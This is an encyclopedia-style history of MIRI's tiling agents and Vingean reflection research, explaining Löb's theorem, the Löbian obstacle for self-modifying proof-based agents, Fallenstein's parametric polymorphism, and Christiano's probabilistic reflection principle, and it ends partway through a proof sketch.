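# History of the tiling agents and Vingean reflection research program

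## The problem of an agent trusting its successor

The tiling agents program is research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It studies how an agent that reasons by mathematical proof could justify building a successor that reasons as well as it does, or better. A successor is any agent that another agent builds, including a later version of itself with modified code. Justifying one is difficult because a theorem of mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955 seems to imply that an agent that reasons by proof can approve only successors whose mathematics is weaker than its own.

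Most of the work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI's history, the original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and most of the organisation's research shifted to that problem.

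MIRI cared about agents that rewrite themselves because of a scenario called the intelligence explosion, in which a program improves its own code, the improved version makes further improvements, and so on until the result far surpasses human intelligence. People could inspect the first version, but the safety of later ones would depend largely on how each version reasoned when it approved the next. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, compares the situation to that of a parent and child, in that a parent's total effect on the world includes the effects of whatever its descendants do.

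The parent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because an agent that could would already be as smart as the successor (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). MIRI's researchers call this the Vingean principle, and they call reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection. The parent therefore has to decide whether to trust the successor by reasoning in general terms from the successor's design.

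### Proof, provability and soundness

MIRI concedes that real AI systems are unlikely to act on formal proofs alone, but defends its use of proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) also argues that risk accumulates when a system approves changes to its own code by statistical testing. If each change carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a hundred changes is only about 37%. Proofs don't add risk at each step in this way, because if the axioms are true, all the conclusions are true, however many there are.

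A formal theory consists of a precise language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a simple program can check it line by line. A sentence is provable in a theory if some proof in that theory ends with it. The theories that matter most here are Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

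A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, because a theory can prove a falsehood without contradicting itself.

Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers. A claim such as "this sentence has a proof in Peano arithmetic" then becomes a claim about numbers, and Peano arithmetic can express it. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable". The soundness schema of a theory is the set of all sentences of the form □φ → φ ("if this theory proves φ, then φ is true").

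### Two registers and twenty dollars

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Two registers, each holding a number, start at zero. Setting them to numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12 pays $20. Leaving them at zero pays nothing, and any other setting costs $1,000. A parent agent considers building a successor to do the job. The successor will write a pair of numbers only if it finds a proof, in some theory T, that the pair is correct.

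The answer is 2 and 6. In a case this small, the parent could sensibly work out the numbers and write them in, or simulate the successor's program and look at the result. But the example stands for a case where the successor is the better reasoner, which makes both impossible, so the parent has to decide from the successor's design. It reasons as follows.

1. The successor's code allows only two outcomes. It leaves the registers at zero, or it writes some pair *a*, *b* for which it has found a proof in T that *a* + *b* = 8 and *a* × *b* = 12.
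2. If it leaves the registers at zero, nothing is lost.
3. If it writes a pair, then T proves that *a* + *b* = 8 and *a* × *b* = 12.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so *a* + *b* really is 8 and *a* × *b* really is 12.
5. The successor therefore earns either $20 or nothing, and building it cannot lose money.

Every line except the fourth is routine. The parent can establish how the successor's code works by reading it, and the problem specifies the payoffs. In the fourth line, the parent infers that a statement is true because it has a proof. For this it needs the soundness schema of T, or at least the part that concerns pairs of numbers.

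The parent needs the schema because it has no proof in front of it. It knows only that there will be one, for a pair it has not identified. If it had the proof for 2 and 6, it could go through the proof and reach the conclusion without the schema. Weaver (2013) draws the same distinction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*: an agent that delegates has to affirm every judgement the other agent might make, which is more than accepting one particular judgement.

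In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give the argument a general form. Their agent has a clever but untrusted component that suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a safe default, such as doing nothing. A checker verifies the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the default. People who believe that T is sound can see that this agent does no worse than the default. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to approve a successor with the same architecture by the same argument its designers had used to approve the agent.

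### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what one could conclude about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb's answer, three years later, went well beyond the question. For any theory T that contains basic arithmetic:

*If T proves □A → A, then T already proves A.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers. Yet by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves an instance □A → A of its own soundness schema only in the trivial case where it also proves A.

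The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, a general method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Assume that T proves □A → A. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches it, then runs:

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ (□B → A). B amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A".
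2. Since T proves B → (□B → A), it also proves □B → □(□B → A), and hence □B → (□□B → □A).
3. T proves □B → □□B. Combining this with the previous line, T proves □B → □A.
4. By assumption T proves □A → A, so T proves □B → A.
5. But □B → A is equivalent to B. So T proves B, therefore T proves □B, and therefore T proves A.

This holds for any sentence A, including a false one such as "0 = 1". The sentence "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent, so if T proves it, T also proves 0 = 1. Therefore no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

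### The Löbian obstacle

Now suppose that the parent also reasons in T. Its argument about the registers must cover every pair the successor might write, including wrong ones such as 1 and 1. For that pair, the parent must prove the sentence "if T proves that 1 + 1 = 8 and 1 × 1 = 12, then 1 + 1 = 8 and 1 × 1 = 12". If T proved this sentence, by Löb's theorem T would prove that 1 + 1 = 8. T also proves that 1 + 1 is not 8, so T would be inconsistent.

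A parent with a consistent theory therefore cannot use that theory to rule out that its successor will find a bogus proof, write 1 and 1, and lose $1,000. No such proof exists, but the parent cannot show this, even though the arithmetic involved is simple.

The diagonal lemma makes it possible to extend T to a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, but by Löb's theorem that theory proves everything. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent could then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so its checker would accept any action.

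Giving the successor a stronger theory does not help either. If that theory includes all the axioms of T, T can prove that everything provable in T is also provable in the stronger theory. A proof in T that the stronger theory is sound would therefore yield a proof in T that T is sound, with the same result as before. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015) illustrates this with two imaginary machines, Deep Thought 1.0 and its successor, Deep Thought 2.0, which is better at deduction. In the straightforward model, the older machine can establish that the newer one is reliable only if both are unreliable. An agent that acts on proofs therefore seems able to trust only successors with weaker mathematics than its own, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

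A reader of LaVictoire's notes asked whether the parent could act on a weaker proof, one showing only that *if* its own deductions are reliable, the successor's are too. The agent runs into trouble if it adopts the assumption of its own reliability as a rule, even though anyone who relies on the agent already makes that assumption. If the rule says that the agent's whole system is consistent, including the rule itself, then the system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. If the rule covers only the original theory, say Peano arithmetic, the agent is in effect reasoning in a slightly stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It then meets the same obstacle with any successor that uses the stronger theory.

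The obstacle also arises outside MIRI's models. The Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares consider their agent very similar to it. To make even a small change to its proof searcher, such a machine has to show that the theorems the changed version finds will be true, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to showing this.

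*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the difficulty to standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The three facts about □ have counterparts in these logics, with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" in place of "is provable". Logics of knowledge usually include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which corresponds to the soundness schema. These logics become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. Most uses of them involve no such sentences, so the result matters mainly for agents that reason about their own reasoning, as a self-modifying agent must.

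### A hierarchy that runs out

Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ together with the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. Each theory's axioms then guarantee the soundness of the theories below it, but not its own. Every theory in the series is consistent under a somewhat stronger assumption about sets, the one mathematicians usually make to prove ZFC consistent.

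A parent that reasons in T₁ has no difficulty with the registers if its successor reasons in T₀, because the sentence it needs about each pair of numbers follows directly from its axioms. It therefore builds the successor. But the successor has only T₀ and cannot approve another agent by the same argument. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇, which can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop.

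Starting with a stronger theory delays the end of the chain of rewrites but doesn't prevent it. An agent could start with a theory above all of T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on, and could then approve a successor at any of those levels. But it would have to choose one, and if it chose the millionth, only a million further rewrites would remain. The chain also ends if the agent starts at a higher infinite level, because the levels are indexed by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

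The agent also loses the ability to prove some mathematical statements with each step down. For example, the same hierarchy could be built on Peano arithmetic. A Goodstein sequence is a sequence of whole numbers, defined by a simple rule, that may grow enormously before it falls back to zero. Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence reaches zero for any particular starting number, but not that it does so for all of them. The next theory up proves the general statement, because its extra axioms allow the step from "Peano arithmetic proves this for each number" to "this is true for each number". A parent on the upper level could therefore rely in its plans on a general statement that its successor could not prove.

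An agent design *tiles* if its agents approve successors of the same design, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. The successors need not be exact copies, but *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* counts similar goals as part of the pattern. The hierarchy does not tile, because each successor has a weaker theory than its parent and the last one cannot approve any successor. An agent with an inconsistent theory does tile, but its approval is useless because it can prove that any machine is safe.

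## How the problem was first posed, 2004 to 2012

Yudkowsky raised the problem in October 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of smarter-than-human AI, in a thread called *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. His example was Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Much of the discussion was about whether such a machine has to trust a new proof checker, or only has to know that the new checker agrees with the old one. The same disagreement came up again in 2011 and 2012, by which time people were testing their proposals on small formal models.

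### How the Gödel machine works

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes a computer whose starting program consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The utility function accounts for the resources used by computation, including the search for proofs.

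The searcher generates pairs, each containing a candidate proof and a program that would rewrite the machine's code. If the proof shows that running the program now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine runs the program. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The searcher can extend a proof only through a fixed set of six instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem.

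Schmidhuber considered the ability to rewrite the proof searcher a major advantage over Marcus Hutter's earlier designs, which had fixed searchers and could never remove their own enormous inefficiencies. He also proved that any rewrite his machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms and resources. The machine rewrites its code only if it can prove that doing so beats leaving the code alone and continuing to search, and the value of continuing already includes any better rewrites it might find later.

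The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. Schmidhuber acknowledged this limit but was not worried by it, since humans cannot do much either where no proof exists.

### The 2004 exchange

Yudkowsky claimed that before the machine switches to a new proof verifier, it must prove that whatever the new verifier accepts is true. This amounts to proving a soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem the machine cannot do that for a theory as strong as its own.

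Michael Roy Ames (2004) replied on 19 October that humans make decisions with a reasonable level of doubt and then move on. Ames suggested that the designers of an AI could likewise choose an arbitrarily small level of doubt, and that the AI could check its proposed improvements against the world. Ames also wondered whether the difficulty arose only for someone planning to build a Gödel machine. Accepting some doubt avoids the demand for proof, but it doesn't explain how a system should work out how much to doubt its own reasoning.

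Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thought Yudkowsky was asking the machine to prove too much. Goertzel proposed the weaker condition that if the new verifier accepts a statement, either the statement is true or the old verifier would have accepted it too. Dai pointed out that a new theorem prover is meant to find proofs faster, not to prove more theorems, so the machine only needs to show that the new prover proves exactly the same theorems as the current one. Such a proof compares two programs without referring to truth, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

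Yudkowsky answered on 21 October 2004 that this would change Schmidhuber's design, because the machine accepts a rewrite only if it raises expected utility, and a system that does the same thing faster is not always better. If the problem solver keeps pressing a button that delivers a painful electric shock, a rewrite that makes it run twice as fast produces twice as many shocks. To conclude that a faster verifier is an improvement, the machine has to assume that the existing verifier works well, which is an assumption about its own reliability.

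Yudkowsky then sketched a possible fix, in which the machine would apply one of two tests to each proposed rewrite of itself. A rewrite of the verifier would pass if the machine could prove that the old verifier would accept every proof the new one accepts. A rewrite of any other part would have to raise expected utility, assuming that the verifier accepts only correct theorems. He was not sure that this assumption was permissible, and he warned that the argument might contain a fatal flaw because he had not formalised it. Even if the fix worked, some parts of the machine, such as the interface between the verifier and the rest, could never change, so Schmidhuber's claim of full self-modification would no longer hold.

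The repair would not have satisfied him anyway. He wanted an AI that could weigh different systems of mathematics against each other, such as classical and intuitionistic mathematics, the second of which does not accept in general that every statement is either true or false. A rule that ties each verifier to the previous one prevents the AI from making that kind of judgement.

Dai thought that the machine could do without a second test if its designers chose the axioms carefully. Under the right axioms, the only way to prove that a new verifier raises expected utility would be to prove that it accepts the same proofs faster. He conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not correct mistakes in its own axioms. In his reply of 22 October 2004, Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. Alpha-beta search, a standard shortcut in game-playing programs, always gives the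 same result as an exhaustive search, and one can prove this as an ordinary theorem. It seemed to him a different kind of problem to prove that a shortcut is *probably* worth having when it works only some of the time. He knew of no formal system for expected utility in which to state that problem, let alone one that covered a theorem prover rewriting other programs.

Goertzel also suggested giving up consistency, since an inconsistent system could reach states of mind that nobody could predict from its axioms. Yudkowsky approved of paraconsistent reasoning, in which one contradiction does not make every statement provable, and thought that people reason in something like this way. But he held that an actual contradiction should always count as a mistake. An inconsistent system can easily prove that arithmetic is consistent, but only because it can prove any statement at all.

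### The 2011 talk and the discussion after it

Yudkowsky presented the problem to a larger audience in 2011 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. His talk covered open problems in Friendly AI, his name for AI that reliably serves human values. Benja Fallenstein later described the first problem, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), as how an AI could replace itself with a better expected utility maximiser that believes in as much mathematics as the original. Yudkowsky explained why the hierarchy of theories does not achieve this. He and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff had also tried various workarounds, none of which solved the core problem.

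The talk prompted a discussion on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had founded for essays on rationality and AI. One participant went back to the 2004 thread and judged Dai's answer correct. Another replied that that answer copies the theorem prover but not the decision rule.

The objection is that proving two provers equivalent does not show that either is worth having, so the machine needs a rule that lets it act on the assumption that its own theory is consistent. With such a rule it can approve a faster prover. But its successor also needs a decision rule, and if it has the same one, it will take actions that are good *if the theory is consistent*. To approve this, the machine must show, without assuming consistency, that these actions are good, which it cannot do. The participant later added that a Gödel machine might get past some of the difficulties by comparing a new design directly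 with its own. It would then treat an agent it could turn into differently from an identical agent it could build some other way.

Someone else asked why the machine had to rewrite all of itself. A fixed program could hold the utility function and search for proofs, and replace only a separate program that acts in the world. The fixed program would find many easy speed-ups for the acting program without having to trust a new version of itself. But the design still treats programs as though they existed outside the world they act on, when a robot running the acting program could, for instance, wreck the computer that holds the fixed one. A fixed program that took this into account would have to reason about what happens to itself, which could bring back the original difficulty.

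The participants also doubted whether a Gödel machine would ever make its first rewrite. It can in simple cases, such as when pressing a certain lever gives the maximum possible reward. The machine can then prove that it should become a program that always presses the lever. But this rewrite goes straight to the best strategy without improving the machine's reasoning.

Even a modest improvement in reasoning runs into the Löbian obstacle. A faster proof checker, for instance, would let the machine examine more proposals in the same time, but the machine could not justify adopting it by arguing that its own proofs are reliable, as a human designer could. It might still find some other justification.

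### Professor Quirrell's game

In August 2012 Fallenstein turned the question into a game. The player starts with a score of one. In each round Professor Quirrell, a character from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, shows the player a computer program, and the player can take the winnings, double down or self-destruct. Taking the winnings ends the game, and self-destructing loses everything. Doubling down doubles the score and starts another round, in which Quirrell shows a new program and the program from the previous round chooses in the player's place.

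Quirrell will bring about self-destruction if he can. The player should therefore accept a program only if it never self-destructs, never accepts a program that does, never accepts a program that accepts such a program, and so on. A program with this property is called *safe*. The game leaves out expected utility comparisons and keeps only the question of whether a rewrite is safe.

Fallenstein first used the game to show how the hierarchy of theories fails. PA(0) is Peano arithmetic, and each PA(*n*+1) is PA(*n*) plus the soundness schema for PA(*n*). The program AI(*n*) searches a vast but finite list of theorems of PA(*n*). If the list includes a theorem that the program on offer is safe, AI(*n*) doubles down. Otherwise, it takes the winnings.

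AI(7) accepts AI(6), because PA(7) contains the soundness schema for PA(6), but it cannot accept another AI(7) by the same argument. Even if Quirrell offers AI(6), then AI(5), and so on, the chain ends at AI(0), which has no weaker theory left to trust.

Fallenstein's alternative used one theory containing an unspecified number K (written κ in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper). The first proof replaced K by K−1 where only a definite number could go, and a commenter noticed the mistake. A day later Fallenstein sketched a new theory in the introduction to *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*. Its axioms covered statements about individual programs, but the argument needed a statement about all programs at once. The full version, posted on 22 August, fixed this problem too.

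The corrected theory, which Fallenstein called PPT, starts with Peano arithmetic and adds a symbol K that stands for some whole number. For every statement F, which may mention K, it has this axiom:

*If K > 0 and PPT proves F, then F holds with K−1 in place of K.*

In the full version, F may also contain a variable, such as one for a program, and the axiom then holds for every value of it. The axiom resembles the soundness schema, but its conclusion is slightly weaker than what PPT proved. If PPT proves that a program is safe for K steps, one may conclude only that it is safe for K−1 steps.

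None of the axioms says which number K is. They are all true whatever number one chooses, and Fallenstein proved this by induction:

1. If K is 0, the condition "K > 0" is false. The new axioms then make no claim, so they are true.
2. Suppose that the axioms are all true when K is some number *n*. Everything PPT proves is then also true when K is *n*.
3. Now let K be *n*+1, and suppose that PPT proves F. By the previous step, F is true with *n* in place of K. But *n* is now K−1, so F is true with K−1 in place of K, which is what the axiom says.
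4. The axioms are therefore true for K = 0, hence for K = 1, hence for K = 2, and so on.

PPT is consistent because its axioms are true under some interpretation. Herreshoff nevertheless asked why Löb's theorem did not make it inconsistent. The sentence "0 = 1" does not mention K, so replacing K by K−1 does not change it, and the axiom for it looks like an instance of the schema that Löb's theorem forbids. But the axiom applies only if K > 0, which PPT cannot prove because its axioms are also true when K is 0. PPT therefore cannot prove the unconditional statement "if PPT proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which Löb's theorem requires.

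The program that plays the game with PPT searches its list of theorems for proof that the program on offer is "safe for K steps", meaning that Quirrell cannot cause self-destruction within K rounds of that program taking control. If the search succeeds, the player doubles down. Everything PPT proves is true for every value of K, so any program the player accepts is safe for any number of steps.

The program also accepts itself. PPT can prove the following about it:

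1. If the program accepts some program *p*, then PPT proves that *p* is safe for K steps. This follows from reading the code.
2. By the axiom, if K > 0, *p* really is safe for K−1 steps.
3. The program never chooses self-destruction itself, and whatever it hands control to is safe for the remaining K−1 steps. So it is safe for K steps. (If K is 0, there is nothing to prove.)

The program finds this last statement on its list and doubles down on itself. It does so without working out which programs it would accept later, a small instance of trusting a successor without predicting its choices. The argument requires only that the program act on a proof, so it also covers versions that search through more theorems.

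Both the hierarchy and PPT give a successor one step less trust than its parent. In the hierarchy, the level is part of the program's code, so each successor needs different code with a lower number. PPT leaves the number unspecified, so parent and successor can have the same code and the same theory. Fallenstein called this the "parametric polymorphism trick", after a feature of programming languages that lets one piece of code work on many types of data. PPT similarly lets one proof hold at every level.

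Fallenstein did not claim to have solved the problem, and wrote in the first post that the idea might be just a hack, that the proof depends on the game being divided into rounds, and that it might not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility. A year later, Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concluded that technical methods could avoid the Löbian obstacle but only partly addressed the puzzles behind it.

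### Programs that recognise themselves

A program can contain a description of its own code, using a technique called quining after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A player in Quirrell's game could use this to accept only exact copies of itself. The strategy is safe, but an AI that followed it could not improve itself, because it would reject any change to its code.

Dai found a more flexible version. His program accepts another program if it can prove that the other never self-destructs and never doubles down where his own algorithm would not. This is close to his 2004 proposal, since it compares the successor's behaviour with the parent's and does not check whether the successor's theory is sound. The program should accept faster and more compact versions of itself, and versions that use a higher level of the hierarchy PA(*n*). But Dai agreed with a commenter that the higher levels gave only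 an illusion of self-improvement, because the program can never go beyond the theory that combines all of them.

Fallenstein doubted that a successor could be much better than its parent if it was allowed to do only what its parent would do. Dai's program, however, handled the game well. When he emailed Fallenstein to ask for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve and self-recognition could not, Fallenstein did not have one yet.

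Yudkowsky objected to self-recognition because it makes changing one's own code a special case. He and Herreshoff had considered several such schemes, all with one rule for "modify self" and another for "do something in the environment". Such an agent can trust a new version of its code, but if it builds the same program out of transistors, it has no reason to trust the result. It draws an arbitrary line between itself and the rest of the world, and trusts mathematics more on one side than on the other. It also cannot choose all its actions by their predicted consequences, even though rewriting its code and building a machine can have the same consequences. Yudkowsky still thought the schemes were worth exploring.

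Dai replied that updateless decision theory (UDT), which he had devised, might already avoid the special case. UDT picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In the version Dai had in mind, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every input, and evaluates each policy assuming that all the agent's copies follow it too. Such an agent does not need a separate proof that a copy of itself will behave well when it considers sending that copy into the world.

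Yudkowsky answered that many kinds of agent can trust a successor whose exact strategy they know in advance, but that he was interested in successors with more memory and faster processors, whose strategy the parent cannot know. At a workshop in April 2013, he stated the Vingean principle as a formal requirement: a proof about a successor may refer to its actions in general, as in "for every action it takes", but may not go through them one by one. A parent that had to check each combination of action, observation and state of the world could generally build only successors much smaller than itself.

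Another commenter disputed that self-recognition requires such predictions. In their variant of the game, Quirrell encrypts the programs. Decryption takes longer each round, and the time limit rises to match. The starting program cannot work out what most of its successors will face. But each program can decrypt the next one, try to prove that the two are equivalent, and accept it if the proof succeeds. The variant is a good reply to the objection that the parent must predict what the successor will do, but it does not address the complaint about the line between self and world.

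### Whether logical uncertainty would dissolve the problem

Dai's more far-reaching suggestion was that the problem might disappear once AI systems stopped relying on proof alone. An AI might have to decide, for example, whether to look for a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. No such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nobody had proved, so the AI would need to judge how likely the conjecture is. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. Dai asked why an AI that could make such judgements could not also build a successor whose proof system it was unable to prove sound. It would weigh the system's power against the risk of error, as a human would.

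Another participant could not see how calling a result uncertain would remove the difficulty with Löb's theorem, and asked for a concrete sketch. Dai did not offer one, but he thought that a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements might not be subject to any equivalent of the theorem. If it was, the problem and its solution might be so different that work on proof-based agents would help little.

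Fallenstein recalled that Yudkowsky had taken a question about this after his 2011 talk. He and Herreshoff had looked for a solution in logical uncertainty without success. Fallenstein expected that both problems would need solving, and that self-reference would cause trouble for probabilities too once someone had a definite proposal to test. Until then, it made sense to study the rewriting problem with proofs, which people understood much better.

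Dai would have put logical uncertainty first if speed of progress had been the only concern. But he thought results about it would help anyone trying to build a powerful AI, safe or not, whereas work on self-trust mattered mainly to people who wanted a safe one. He therefore suggested that it might be better for researchers to keep their attention on Löb's theorem.

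## The first workshops and the attempt to use probabilities, 2012 to 2013

The Singularity Institute held a workshop in Berkeley from 11 to 18 November 2012, which it regarded as an experiment. Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley brought a specific proposal for using probabilities. The only other participants were Yudkowsky and two people from Google, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

Christiano proposed that a mathematical system might be able to describe its own probabilities correctly, even though no such system can define which of its own sentences are true. Yudkowsky recalled in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his March 2013 LessWrong post announcing the result, that the group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that looked as if it might both work and help.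 The four wrote it up as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013).

### The institute turns to mathematics

Until then, the institute had put most of its effort into outreach, such as the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. When MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January, it added that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The institute's rationality courses had already moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

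In April, MIRI (2013) set out a strategy that put mathematics first. It classed the open problems of Friendly AI as mathematics if people could already state them precisely, as with the Löbian obstacle, and as philosophy otherwise. Mathematicians could take an interest in the mathematics problems without sharing MIRI's views about AI, whereas good work on philosophy or strategy was hard to buy. MIRI also thought institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were better placed to do outreach.

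MIRI was small at the time. According to its *March Newsletter* (2013), a winter fundraiser had brought in $230,000 for the year. MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each, and preferred them to hiring because they were a cheap way to find out which problems and people were promising. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

The second workshop ran from 3 to 24 April 2013. The original four returned, and eight others joined them: Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Andrew Critch, Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Jacob Steinhardt, Jessica Taylor and Qiaochu Yuan. Only five people stayed for all three weeks. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists three results:

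- The participants found an improved version of Christiano's principle.
- They improved Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism.
- They extended LaVictoire's work on programs that read each other's code and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem helps here, because it lets two such programs complete their proofs about each other.

MIRI held five workshops in 2013, each a week long except the one in April. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counts 35 researchers who attended at least one. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but almost all were under 30 and had published little. Nate Soares, then at Google, prepared by working through several textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, concluded that the workshops needed more experienced people. He also reported that the strong researchers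 he approached often found MIRI's work too informal, or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

### Tarski's theorem

The November result concerns a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Suppose a language can code its own sentences as numbers and contains a predicate True such that True('φ') is equivalent to φ for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not true". G is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. So no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own language.

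This matters for self-trust because the soundness schema consists of infinitely many separate sentences. Saying in a single sentence that everything a theory proves is true requires a definition of truth. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, but not for all sentences.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the paper on two standard responses. The more popular one defines truth for each language in a richer language, which produces a tower much like the hierarchy of theories that runs out. The other allows some sentences to be neither true nor false, but the language then cannot express which sentences these are, and they include many ordinary statements about the system itself as well as the paradoxes. Christiano and his co-authors proposed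 giving every sentence a probability instead.

### The reflection principle

Let T be a theory such as ZFC, and let P be a function that assigns a number to every sentence in T's language. A model is a mathematical structure in which each of these sentences is true or false. The paper calls P *coherent* if the models can be given weights that add up to 1, so that P(φ) is always the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A coherent P gives every tautology probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0. If all the weight is on models in which T's axioms are true, P also gives probability 1 to everything T proves.

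The next step is to add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. Here P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and P('φ') is the expression for it inside a sentence. Coherence alone does not make the two agree, since P could give probability 1 to both φ and the sentence "P('φ') is not 1".

An obvious remedy, though no P can satisfy it, is to require for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b* that *a* < P(φ) < *b* exactly when P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "*a* < P('φ') < *b*". *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why, using a sentence G that is equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the requirement says that P assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", and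 the requirement implies that P(G) is less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

The authors therefore kept only one direction:

*If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.*

The intervals are open, so they exclude their endpoints. If P(φ) is 0.7, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and the same holds for any smaller margin of error. P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is exactly 0.7. A weaker converse follows, with the endpoints included. If P assigns positive probability to "*a* ≤ P('φ') ≤ *b*", then P(φ) lies between *a* and *b*, inclusive.

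Yudkowsky illustrated the principle with a sentence G, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", and there are three cases.

1. If P(G) is below 0.3, P is certain that P('G') < 0.3. This is what G states, so P(G) would have to be 1.
2. If P(G) is above 0.3, P is certain that P('G') > 0.3. Then G is certainly false, so P(G) would have to be 0.
3. The only remaining value is exactly 0.3. Every open interval that contains 0.3 extends to both sides of it, so the principle does not settle on which side P('G') lies.

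An agent with these beliefs is sure that its probability for G is between 29.99% and 30.01%. It assigns a 30% chance to that probability being slightly under 30%, and a 70% chance to it not being under. These numbers are consistent because G states that its probability is under 30%, so the agent gives G itself a 30% chance. A LessWrong reader put the sentence to a friend studying physics, who after two minutes suggested a belief concentrated in a spike at 30%.

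### Why such a P exists

The example shows what P must do with one sentence. The main theorem is that if T is consistent, a single P can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once. The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Consider all coherent functions that give T probability 1.
2. For each such function P, list every sentence of the form "*a* < P('φ') < *b*" that is correct about P.
3. Let *f*(P) be the set of all functions from step 1 that give probability 1 to the whole list. They describe P accurately, but their own probabilities may be quite different from P's.
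4. Find a P that belongs to its own set *f*(P). It then describes itself accurately, as the reflection principle requires.

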